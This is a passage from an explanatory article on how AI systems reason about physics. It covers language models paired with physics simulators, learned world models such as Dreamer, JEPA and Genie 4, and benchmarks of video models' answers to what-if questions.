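| Predictions | 43.9 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Counterfactuals | 23.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| Reaching a goal | 22.4 | 69.1 | 67.2 |

The lead over GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 received only eight frames from each video, while Gemini received the whole video. A collision can easily fall between two frames, so GPT-5.5 would probably have scored higher with more frames. The comparison with Gemini 3 Flash is fairer because the same model does the reasoning with and without the simulator. The simulator more than quadrupled its score on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions.

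On ContPhy the advantage is smaller, and GPT-5.5 did better on counterfactual questions even with its eight frames. Soft materials are harder to simulate than colliding blocks because a cloth or a fluid keeps changing shape, and the system has to reconstruct the changing shape from video. Some questions may also need less precision. To tell which of four containers a fluid would reach if someone removed a stick, it can be enough to see which way the remaining sticks slope.

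The system also answered 71.7% of questions correctly on 60 real videos, against 43.3% for GPT-5.5 and 33.3% for Gemini alone. However, there were only 20 videos of each kind. The simulator raised Gemini's score from 12 correct answers to 14 for bouncing balls and from 4 to 17 for billiards. The reference answers for billiards are human judgments, because nobody could film what would have happened without one of the balls. The researchers kept only the cases in which observers were highly confident.

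### Seeing the scene or running it?

The simulator comes with tools that outline and track the objects, and these might have helped Gemini even without a simulation. To separate the two effects, *Asking the World* tested four versions of the system on 100 scenes from each set.

| What Gemini 3 Flash had | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Video, outlines, tracks and geometry | 42.1% | 51.4% |
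| The same, plus one simulated world without revision | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| The full system, which revises and probes further | 82.3% | 68.0% |

On CLEVRER, better perception added 7 points and running a simulation added another 33. The difference was largest on counterfactual questions. With full tracks of every object but no simulator, Gemini answered 9.7% correctly, no better than guessing. With a single simulated world, it answered 70.8% correctly. On ContPhy, better perception added 4 points, simulation added 8 more, and the chance to revise added another 9.

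Perception still matters once a system can simulate. Removing the record that tied each object's appearance to its identity in the simulation lowered the full system's score on CLEVRER from 82.3% to 70.1%. A simulator depends on accurate tracks, which seem to be of little use to a model that can't compute where the objects would otherwise have gone.

A simulator with the wrong parameters can be worse than none. When the system used default values instead of fitting them to the video, it correctly answered only 26.7% of the CLEVRER questions, fewer than Gemini did from the video alone. It scored 1.1% on counterfactuals, far below chance, because it reliably computed the wrong collisions. It still got 97% of the prediction questions right, because it predicts by continuing the motion it has just measured in the latest part of the video. For a counterfactual, it has to replay the scene without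 one of its objects and compute collisions that never took place, and their outcomes depend on how bouncy and slippery the objects are.

Fitting the parameters helped only when the search was good. With the same number of simulation runs, random sampling gave 43.4%, while sampling near the best values found so far gave 82.8%. The median error in the simulated paths was 3.5 centimetres with random sampling and 0.8 centimetres with the better search.

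### When a model should simulate

Simulation takes more computation than writing a chain of thought, and it isn't always more accurate. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on questions about fluids running through obstacles and about bouncing balls. The simulator was a video-generation model rather than a physics engine. For a counterfactual question, an image model first edits the opening of the video, for example by removing a stick. The video model then generates what follows, and a vision-language model answers the question from the result.

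On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation beat chain of thought by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the reasoning model and by 17 points with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Chain of thought did better on questions about properties, such as which ball is bouncier, leading by 27 points for bouncing balls. This is probably because the original video already shows how bouncy each ball is, so generating another video adds nothing. Results on prediction questions were mixed.

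Even where simulation beat the other methods, its answers were often wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 54% on the fluid counterfactuals with simulation, and only 44% when it reasoned at greater length about the generated video. The method also skips the first step in Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, which is to infer hidden properties, such as a fluid's density, from the original video. It depends on the video model to supply them instead.

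Wang and colleagues then trained a small network to choose between the two methods for each question. They ran each method five times on every training question, and the network learned to predict from the question and the first frame which was more likely to succeed. It chose simulation only when it estimated the probability that simulation was the better method at above 0.53, instead of 0.5, to account for the extra computation. With Gemini 3 Pro, it sent 48% of counterfactual questions to simulation but only 28% of property questions, although it wasn't given the question types. The combination had the best average accuracy and came close to the better method in every category.

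When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro whether a question needed a simulator, it nearly always answered no, even for counterfactual questions, where simulation would often have helped. A router trained to make this decision from the small model's successes and failures also worked for Gemini, which suggests that whether to use a simulator depends more on the type of question than on the model.

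### Writing the simulator as code

The systems described so far use simulators that engineers built. A language model can also write its own simulator, which avoids the limits of an existing engine, but the program may run without errors and still get the physics wrong.

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write simulations of scenes such as a ball on a trampoline or raindrops hitting water. Experts wrote checks that each simulation had to pass. One required a ball's first rebound to reach between 60% and 95% of the height from which it fell. The experts' own programs passed 98.6% of the checks. The best general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 23.8%, with every check counted as failed if the program crashed. Xie and colleagues then trained three copies of an open model, one to write the code, one to correct its errors and one to refine its parameters.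 Together they passed 70.6%. Without that training, copies in the same three roles passed only 30.4%, so most of the gain came from teaching them about typical mistakes in simulation code.

The general models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and programs by current models are far more reliable, at least for simpler scenes. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 500 visual puzzles and compared their scores with the published scores of models that generate video directly. Each puzzle gave a picture and an instruction, and required a video as the answer. The agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote programs that drew the answer. They scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1, while the best video model scored 0.67, although its developers had trained it on the same kinds of puzzle. Many of the puzzles don't involve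 physics, and all of them use flat colours and exact shapes, which suit a program much better than real footage would.

A model also has to interpret what the simulator returns. A run produces long lists of positions and speeds, and Memery and Subr (2026) found in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* that language models reason poorly from them. They wrote a search procedure that creates small programs, each of which detects one kind of event, such as a bounce or a ball rolling over an obstacle. Language models summarised runs and answered questions about them better when given the list of events instead of the numbers. The engine in *Asking the World* similarly returns collisions and other events in time order.

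### Who does the understanding?

With a simulator, Gemini 3 Flash answers many what-if questions that it can't answer alone. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure understanding by such answers, so on their account Gemini and the simulator together understand collisions better than Gemini does alone.

The ablations show that the system needs both the language model and the physics engine. Gemini could not predict where the objects would have gone, even when given the tracks of every object. The engine did worse than guessing with its default parameters. An ordinary search algorithm found the right parameters, while Gemini identified the relevant objects and their materials, chose what to change, and picked out the results that answered the question. Davis and Marcus argued that these decisions can be harder than the simulation itself. The system does not depend entirely on Gemini, since it still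 reached 76.3% on the CLEVRER scenes with a Qwen model in the same role.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models know when to use a simulator and can tell when its results are absurd. Gemini 3 Flash revised its choices when the simulated motion did not match the video, which improved its score by 7 to 9 points. Gemini 3 Pro did not recognise when it needed a simulator. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek R1 had the third-highest average accuracy, but only about half of the figures in its reasoning came from its measurements, and it apparently relied on prior knowledge for much of the rest.

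Simulators also differ in which what-if questions they can help answer. In *Asking the World*, the engine for rigid objects lets Gemini remove an object, but Gemini can make other changes only if the developers have provided for them. A model that writes its own simulator can change anything it has represented, so the range of questions it can answer depends more on what it knows.

When a program gives the correct answer, that doesn't show whether the program worked it out or the model did so beforehand. Luo and colleagues describe a puzzle with three circles of increasing size and four candidates for the next one. Claude's program measured the circles (21, 39 and 57 pixels across), found that each was 18 pixels wider than the last, and looked for a candidate 75 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra had already worked out the answer, and its program only highlighted that candidate at fixed coordinates.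 Luo and colleagues told such programs apart by running each one on another puzzle of the same type. Claude's program would find the new answer, while GPT-6 Astra's would highlight the same spot as before.

The same test would work for a program that simulates the mug. If someone changes the push from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second and the simulated mug still falls, the program is only repeating an answer the model had already reached. That would not show that the model lacks understanding. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the three, with one attempt at each of 500 puzzles, so it must have worked out most of the answers from scratch, before or while it wrote the programs. To find out what a model understands, researchers have to vary the question they give the model as well as the input to its program.

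Another approach uses the simulator only in training. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, first tried having models write simulations, but the code often failed or got the physics wrong. They then generated random scenes in MuJoCo, turned the results into questions and trained language models to answer them. They dropped a question if the answer stayed the same after they removed part of the scene or glued parts together, because a model could then answer it correctly without considering the whole scene.

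After this training, models of five sizes improved by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, or three to six more problems out of 77. The gain is modest, but the models had no simulator to consult during the test, so they had learned something from the simulator that they could apply to problems written by people.

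## How can a network learn its own simulator?

Nobody has written a good transition rule for most of what happens in a kitchen. Physics engines handle mugs and plates well, but they can only roughly imitate slicing bread or wringing out a wet cloth. The simulator in *Asking the World* helped much less with cloth and fluids than with colliding blocks. A network can instead learn the transition rule from recordings of how situations changed.

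Such a network needs examples, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. It also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far a prediction was from what actually happened. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. For a transition rule f, the simplest loss is the squared difference:

```
loss = | f(s(t), a(t)) − s(t+1) |²
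```

Suppose someone films the sliding mug, notes its position and speed every 0.1 seconds, and trains a network on these recordings. The mug loses 0.29 metres per second in each interval while it slides, so the network learns to subtract that amount without being told about friction. It also learns that a mug moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.135 metres in the next interval. Explicit Euler with the same time step gives 0.150 metres, so a learned rule can take longer steps without making the same error. But on a smoother table the network would still subtract 0.29, unless the state includes the friction or the network can infer it from the mug's recent motion.

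A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. The main designs represent the state differently, so their losses compare different things.

### Objects that act on one another

The simplest case is one where the program already has a list of the objects. In 2016 Peter Battaglia, who had led the tower experiments, and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the *interaction network*, which consists of two small networks, R and O:

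```
effect(i, j)      = R(object i, object j)
new velocity of j = O(object j, sum of effect(i, j) over all i)
loss              = sum over j of | predicted velocity − true velocity |²
```

R takes two objects, such as a mug and the glass it is about to hit, and computes the effect of one on the other. O takes an object and the sum of the effects on it, and computes the object's new velocity. The program then moves every object at its new velocity and repeats the process, as a physics engine does. The output is a list of positions and velocities that a person or another program can read directly.

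The network uses the same R for every pair of objects and the same O for every object, so it can simulate scenes with more objects than it saw in training. In a tower of ten blocks, it applies R to 90 ordered pairs. Later versions reduce the computation by connecting only objects that are close together.

In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Stanford used this approach to simulate water, sand and a gooey material, each represented as thousands of particles. The trained network could simulate scenes with at least ten times as many particles as it had trained on. Small mistakes can grow over a long rollout because each predicted state becomes the input for the next, a problem known as *compounding error*. To help the network cope with its own inaccurate predictions, the researchers added small random errors to its inputs during training.

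These networks learned from the output of conventional simulators, which record the position of every particle. For a material without a good simulator, someone would have to measure the particles in a real sample, and a camera captures only the surface of a heap of sand. The design therefore works best where a physics engine or an object tracker can supply these positions.

### Compressing what the camera sees

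Even a colour picture only 64 pixels wide and 64 high from a robot's camera contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them don't help predict where the mug is going. A *latent dynamics model* compresses each picture into a short code, the *latent state*, and learns a transition rule for the codes.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber were the first to make a learned simulator work at scale on pixels, in 2018. Their agent had an encoder that compressed each picture, a recurrent network (one with a memory) that predicted the encoder's next output, and a controller that chose actions. They trained the controller on sequences predicted by the recurrent network instead of on the real game. The idea revived a design Schmidhuber had published in 1990.

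The Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, trains the encoder and the forecaster together. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the usual structure as four functions. Here x is the picture, a the action, z the latent state and h the memory, and a hat marks a prediction:

```
memory:      h(t) = H(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
encoder:     z(t) from E(h(t), x(t))
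forecaster:  ẑ(t) from F(h(t))
decoder:     x̂(t) from D(h(t), z(t))

loss = picture error + reward error + gap between E's and F's estimates of z(t)
```

The encoder estimates the latent state using the current picture, while the forecaster estimates it without that picture. The last term of the loss pulls the two estimates together. The picture error, the difference between x̂ and x, forces the latent state to keep enough information for the decoder to redraw the scene. The reward error measures how well the model predicts the agent's score in the task.

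After training, the program can run without a camera. It replaces E with F and feeds in one imagined action after another (*DreamTest*, 2026). The memory matters because a single picture doesn't show how fast the mug is moving, but several in a row do. The model also draws each latent state at random from a distribution, so repeated rollouts from the same start can end differently, as in a Monte Carlo simulation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version of Dreamer, which learned more than 150 different tasks with a single configuration.

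Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, the latest numbered version. It replaces the recurrent forecaster with a much larger network of the kind used for generating video, and learns in three phases:

1. *Learn the world.* One network learns to compress video frames into codes and redraw them, often with much of the picture hidden. A second learns to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions.
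2. *Learn the task.* The second network also learns to predict what human players did and when they earned a reward.
3. *Practise in imagination.* The program generates rollouts, scores them with the predicted rewards, and adjusts only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward.

The network that predicts codes learns by removing noise. Suppose one number in the next frame's code is 0.8. The program mixes it with a random number, say −0.4, in proportions of one to three, which gives −0.1. The network receives this mixture, the earlier codes and the actions, and has to recover 0.8. Its basic loss is the squared difference between the code it recovers and the true one. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Different noise can lead to different futures. A network trained to output the next frame directly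 with a squared-error loss would do best by predicting the average of all possible futures, so a mug that might tip left or right would come out as a blur.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against compounding error. Networks of this type often predict the direction from the noise to the clean data, but this caused subtle errors to build up in long videos, so Dreamer 4 predicts the clean code itself. During rollouts, the program also adds a little noise to the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

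The agent trained only on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, without playing the game itself during training. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games. That rate is low, but finding a diamond takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone. The larger model generates rollouts more slowly than its predecessors, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now covers Dreamer 4.

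Most video comes without a record of anyone's actions, so it matters how many such records a model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all the videos but supplied the players' actions for only some of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model improved 85% as much as it did with all 2,541 hours on one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% as much on another. With 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%. In another test, the model received actions only from the game's ordinary landscape. It still handled actions well in two other regions, with different blocks and colours, that it had seen only in videos without actions.

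### Predicting a code instead of a picture

If the mug holds hot coffee, Dreamer's decoder has to redraw the steam, although nobody can predict its curls and they don't affect where the mug will stop. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, has no decoder. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed the design in 2022. It has an encoder E, which turns a picture into a code, and a predictor P, which takes the code and an action and predicts the code of the next picture:

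```
loss = | P(E(x(t)), a(t)) − E(x(t+1)) |²
```

According to *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), predicting codes instead of pictures is attractive because the encoder needs to keep only the features that help to predict one step ahead. But the network itself produces the codes it is trained to predict, so the loss is zero if the encoder gives every picture the code (0, 0) and the predictor always answers (0, 0). *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes this failure, called *collapse*, as making prediction trivial and the model useless for anything else. Dreamer's picture error prevents collapse, because no decoder can redraw different scenes from the same code.

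JEPA researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. One is to produce the target code with a second encoder, whose internal numbers are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training doesn't adjust the second encoder directly, so it can't directly push both encoders toward the same easy answer. A constant code would still give zero loss, but in practice training rarely ends up there.

Other methods change the loss. VICReg adds a penalty if any number in the code hardly varies across a batch of pictures, and another if two numbers rise and fall together, so that the code doesn't repeat the same information. SIGReg, a newer method by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, measures the codes along many random directions and penalizes them if their values don't form the same bell curve along each. If they did so along every possible direction, the codes would form a round cloud. A constant code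 would give a single spike instead. *MA-JEPA* (2026), a design for several agents acting together, uses both SIGReg and a slow-moving target encoder.

*Sensorimotor World Models* adds a different task. A network is given the codes of two successive pictures and has to work out which action came between them. If the codes were constant, it couldn't tell a push from no push. The task keeps information about the agent's own effects in the codes, but I suspect they could leave out events the agent did not cause, such as a cat jumping onto the table.

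Codes can also be well spread out and still leave out important information. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested a slow-moving target, VICReg and a model trained with SIGReg. All three avoided collapse, but their codes mixed tipped cups with upright ones. An agent that plans with such a model usually judges an action by how close the predicted code is to the goal's code, so a plan that knocks the cup over could look nearly as good as one that leaves it standing. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most remedies for collapse protect the overall statistics of the codes, but that the model can still lose information about causes and effects.

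*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* attributes the problem to training the encoder with the prediction loss. The paper's loss rewards the encoder for telling future states apart, so a constant code scores badly because it would make every candidate equally likely.

The largest JEPA for video is probably V-JEPA 2. *World Models*, a set of lecture slides by LeCun (2026), says it learned from a million hours of video and a million images without labels. In training, the program hides parts of the video, and the network predicts the codes of the whole video. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that after further training on a modest amount of robot data, the model could guide a robot in handling objects without practice on the task, but it had to search through possible actions each time.

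### Video that responds to the user

Video generators can also act as world models if they accept actions while they run. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released in October 2026, starts from a text description or an image and generates a scene that the user can explore and change in real time. The announcement, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), lists features including built-in sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement. Users can type instructions while the scene runs, for example to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. On its *Genie 4* page, Google DeepMind also promises colliding objects, flowing water and plausible chains of cause and effect.

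The page on Genie 4 describes what the model does, but not how Google DeepMind trained it. Video generators commonly learn to remove noise, as Dreamer 4 does, with text or controls as additional inputs. Genie 4 outputs video and sound, but no list of objects or their positions.

A language model helps determine what happens in a Genie 4 scene. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complex request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as it develops and adjusts the steps. In a robotics demonstration, another Gemini model wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions. When a sequence of events looks sensible, the language model may therefore be partly responsible.

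Google DeepMind lists several limits. Details can change and objects may not persist, especially in long sessions, after several complicated instructions, or as the user moves around. Interactions between several independent agents remain difficult to simulate, real places aren't reproduced with perfect accuracy, and written text is often legible only if the user included it in the opening description. Google DeepMind says continuous interaction lasts around a minute, while Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes.

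### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs, a company that builds world models, complains in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that the term covers both a video model with beautiful but impossible flames and a physics engine that faithfully simulates combustion. The company sorts world models by their output, starting from the loop in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a new observation.

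A *renderer* outputs observations, usually pixels for people to look at. World Labs counts Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, as a renderer, and writes of such a model: "It produces what a viewer would see, not what is." Buildings in a generated drone shot may look perfect from above but stop making sense when someone tries to drive between them. A *simulator* outputs the state itself, with shapes and motions that people and programs can use in calculations. A *planner* outputs actions. World Labs adds that the three overlap, because a model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle be able to predict what happens if someone pushes it.

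The object-and-relation networks are simulators in this sense, and Genie 4 is mainly a renderer. Dreamer does some of everything, since it can redraw pictures, apply a transition rule to codes and choose actions. JEPA is hard to place because it predicts a representation of a state, but nobody can read positions directly from that representation.

LeCun defines a world model more narrowly, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. In his slides, he says that world models should not be "world simulators", "digital twins", "generative models" or "video generation systems". World Labs, by contrast, calls simulation the most consequential of the three functions. The two sides partly mean different things by "simulation". LeCun objects to copying the world in full detail, but a JEPA that predicts one code after another still runs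 a model forward in steps, which makes it a simulator in Craik's sense.

### Asking a learned model what if

Suppose the mug is sliding towards a glass. The four designs offer different ways to put a what-if question about it:

| | What if I push harder? | What if the glass were not there? | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-and-relation network | Change the mug's velocity | Delete the glass from the list | Positions and velocities |
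| Dreamer | Feed in another action | Edit the first picture and encode it again | Redrawn picture or predicted reward |
| JEPA | Feed in another action | Edit the first picture and encode it again | Distance to the code of a goal picture |
| Genie 4 | Type an instruction | Start from another picture or description | Watch the video |

A typed instruction is the least precise of these. A user can't ask for exactly 1.7 metres per second and be sure of getting it, and a user who types "the mug falls" has dictated the outcome instead of asking what it would be. To get a useful answer, the user has to specify the push and let the model predict what happens.

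A model that accepts actions can still answer intervention questions wrongly if the people in its training videos chose their actions for reasons the videos don't show. Suppose two tables look alike, but one is rough, with a friction coefficient of 0.35, and the other is smooth, with a coefficient of 0.25. People who know the tables push mugs at 1.5 metres per second on the rough one and 1.2 on the smooth one, and the mugs slide 0.33 and 0.29 metres. A network trained on these videos will learn to predict that a push at 1.5 metres per second sends a mug 0.33 metres. For the same push on the smooth table, it will predict that the mug stops before the edge at 0.40 metres, but the mug would slide far enough to fall, since it would need 0.46 metres to stop. An agent that tries random pushes on both tables avoids this problem because its choices don't depend on the table.

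Hafner and colleagues guarded against two related errors in Dreamer 4. The task description can affect which action the agent chooses, but it can't directly affect the prediction of what follows. Otherwise the model might predict that a player will find diamonds because the player is looking for them. The part of the network that predicts the next frame also learned only from ordinary stretches of play, because training it on the half of the data that showed players succeeding would have made its predictions too optimistic.

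Counterfactual questions are harder still. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes typed changes to a running scene as letting users "model counterfactuals", but by the definitions used here these are interventions. Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals requires inferring the friction from the actual slide, then rerunning the simulation with that value. With an object-and-relation network, a program can search for the friction value that fits, provided friction is among the inputs. Dreamer's memory may also hold information about friction after the slide, but it is mixed with everything else the model has seen, including where the mug ended up, and there is no obvious way to carry only the friction back to the start. It is easier to let the model watch one push and then ask about the next push on the same table, but that is an intervention question. Researchers test the accuracy of the answers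 separately.

### Pixels or codes?

LeCun ends the lecture by advising other scientists to "abandon generative models" in favour of joint-embedding architectures. He argues that generative models "must predict every detail in the data", while a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can ignore what is irrelevant or unpredictable. He also argues that detailed predictions become inaccurate or require too much computation over long periods, and that coarser ones can extend further ahead. For example, someone in New York who wants to get to Paris can predict taking a taxi and a flight without predicting each step down to the street. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds systems on this principle.

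Hafner and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, conclude from Dreamer 4 that "video prediction implicitly learns an understanding of the world". They compared agents that learned by imitating human players. An agent that started from the video-predicting model's codes did better than one that started from Gemma 3, which was trained on text and images with far more data and computing power. Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

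LeCun's slides also state that generative prediction "does not work" for images, video and sensor data. Dreamer 4 and Genie 4 seem to contradict this, since an agent learned a long task inside Dreamer 4 and people can walk around in the worlds Genie 4 generates. The complaint that predicted video is blurry applies to networks that output an average, which models that start from noise don't do. LeCun's remaining objection is that generative prediction is wasteful, and this has some support. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) notes that redrawing pictures can make Dreamer concentrate on details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task. It also notes that earlier versions without redrawing consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks, a gap that the lab's own variant, Dreamer-CDP, aims to close.

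Dreamer and JEPAs both run their rollouts on codes, but they differ in what the code must contain. Dreamer's code must be good enough to redraw the picture, while a JEPA's must be good enough to predict the next code. Suppose there is a small wet patch on the table and a large poster on the wall. Redrawing gives more weight to the poster because it covers more pixels, though the code will probably keep some trace of the patch. A JEPA may drop the poster, as LeCun wants, but it may also drop the patch if the training data rarely showed a mug touching one. If it drops the patch, the model can't usefully answer a question about what the patch would do to the mug, however well its predictor works.

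## Do learned world models answer what-if questions correctly?

A generated video of the sliding mug can succeed in three ways. It can look real, with a convincing mug, table and shadow. It can obey physical law, with the mug slowing at a steady rate until it stops. It can also respond correctly to a different push, so that a harder one carries the mug further. A model that generates the same realistic, physically correct slide for every push succeeds in the first two ways but fails in the third, which matters most to an agent choosing between pushes.

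### Does the video obey the laws?

Early benchmarks mostly tested appearance by comparing the statistics of generated videos with those of unrelated real ones. Physics-IQ, which appeared in 2025, compares each generated video with a recording of the same event. It contains 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives a description and the opening of a recording, then generates the next five seconds. A program checks where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means that the generated video resembles the first take as closely as the second take of the real experiment does.

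Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the 198 test videos. They found that 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement that was not part of the effect being tested. After they corrected these faults and weighted every experiment equally, the order reversed for about a quarter of the pairs in a ranking of six models.

On the corrected benchmark, the best models score less than half of what a repeat of the experiment would. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5, the highest of 17 models in a comparison from 16 September 2026. In October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported 43.6 for a model that starts from a single image and 45.1 for one that continues a clip. The single-image model scored 60.7 for where things moved but only 33.6 when the timing also had to match. The same model scored 36.0 with shorter prompts, so scores depend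 partly on the prompt's wording.

Comparing a model's prediction with a recording tests physical laws only indirectly, since a ball that rolls slightly too far loses points even if its motion breaks no law. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues tested the laws directly. A video doesn't show how many metres a pixel covers, so they measured ratios in which the unknown scale cancels out. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and two pendulums of equal length should swing in time with each other, whatever their weights.

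Eight models generated four videos for each of 40 such tasks, and the best scored 57.76 out of 100. A language model first rated each video for consistency, and any video rated below 80 received no credit for its physics. A low score can therefore mean that a ball vanished halfway through, rather than that it fell incorrectly. Gao and colleagues didn't use an AI judge to score the physics, because such judges are unreliable. In a test they cite, GPT-5.5 answered 64.6% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 88.4% of the questions about objects.

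### One leap or several short steps

In *Chain-of-Time*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the predictions of image generators, which take pictures and text and return a picture, by making them generate the moments in between. The generator was given five frames covering two seconds of a scene, such as a swinging pendulum, a bouncing ball or a mug filling with water. It then drew the scene two seconds later in one step, two one-second steps or four half-second steps, with each new picture added to the sequence. A program located the ball or the water level in the final picture and measured how far it was from the correct position.

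Both main generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, were generally more accurate with finer steps in seven of the eight kinds of scene analysed. Errors grew slowly over the four steps. Adding more steps brought little further improvement.

The answer changed with the number of steps, so the intermediate pictures apparently affected it, unlike the imagery that some language models produce without using it. But the experiment included only prediction questions, which required the generator to continue a motion already in view. It did not test what-if questions, such as what a harder push or a longer string would have changed.

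### Two videos that differ in one thing

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct test of intervention questions. It has 319 pairs of prompts, each pair starting from a real frame captured by a car's camera or taken from recordings of a robot arm, just before an action begins. In one pair, a grey van is driving beside the car at the same speed, and one prompt makes the car accelerate hard while the other makes it brake hard. The model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead, because neither prompt includes the outcome.

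To decide what to vary, an expert on driving and an expert on robot arms each reviewed 500 real videos and listed things that could change the outcome. They dropped time of day, for example, because it changes how a scene looks but not how objects move. The rest fell into six groups:

- surface friction, such as a dry or an icy road
- the material or medium, such as a wooden block or a sponge
- obstacles
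- where the action happens
- how forceful it is
- when it happens relative to other events

If the real frame contradicted a prompt, for instance by showing a sunny road when the prompt called for ice, the researchers edited the frame.

Nine video models generated both videos for every pair, 5,742 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each pair by answering yes-or-no questions on four points:

- *Adherence.* Does each video show the action in its prompt, and do the two actions visibly differ?
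- *Physics.* Is the motion possible, and do the two videos start alike and then diverge as physics predicts?
- *Environment.* Do the background and the other objects stay stable, and do they match across the pair?
- *Outcome.* Do the videos end in different states, and is the difference the right one?

The judge answered the first three questions for both single videos and pairs, and the last only for pairs. On 421 samples that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 82.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% agreement between people.

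| Model | Single videos, average (%) | Pairs, average (%) | Pairs with the right outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 46.1 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
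| CogVideoX1.5 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |

The last column is a better guide to whether a model answers the what-if question than the average for pairs, which Cai and colleagues use to rank models. That average includes the environment check, which a model can pass by generating the same video twice. Cosmos-Predict2 passed that check on 73.0% of pairs but reached the right outcome on 14.7%. Small gaps, such as the one between Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1, are weak evidence of a real difference because human judges disagree about one time in six.

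Pairs pass less often than single videos partly because both videos in a pair must pass. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos. If its successes were independent, both videos would pass about 41% of the time, but only 12.2% of its pairs passed. In 90% of all failures on this check, the two videos showed the same motion.

Cai and colleagues stress that some of these failures can't be detected by watching one video at a time, but their figures suggest that such cases are uncommon. In 314 of the 2,871 pairs, both videos passed every single-video check, and only 8.3% of those 314 pairs reached the wrong outcome. Most wrong answers came with a visible fault in at least one video, often because the model had ignored its instruction. A model that ignores an instruction to show braking may still be able to simulate braking correctly.

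### A law or a familiar pattern?

Models did best when the change produced dramatic movement. On average, the nine models got the outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that varied force and 14.2% of pairs that varied friction. They did worst on a task that varied an object's mass, getting 7.4% right. Friction is no harder to simulate than force, so Cai and colleagues think models respond more to visible cues than to hidden physical properties.

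One example shows a car braking on a dry road and on a frozen one. The model drew the snow correctly, but the car stopped in about the same distance on both. In another example, a robot gripper closed before it reached a marker and still picked the marker up. The model seems to have learned that grippers near objects lift them, regardless of the order of events.

Uneven results on similar tasks also suggest that the models learned patterns rather than physical laws. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 83% of pairs that compared accelerating with driving on, but in none that compared braking with driving on. Veo 3.1 scored 100% and 28%, respectively. The same law relates speed to distance in both cases, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both. Each task had only 18 scenes, and Cai and colleagues did not trace the failures to the training data. Still, the results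 resemble those of the language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers closed a few streets.

### The same hidden current

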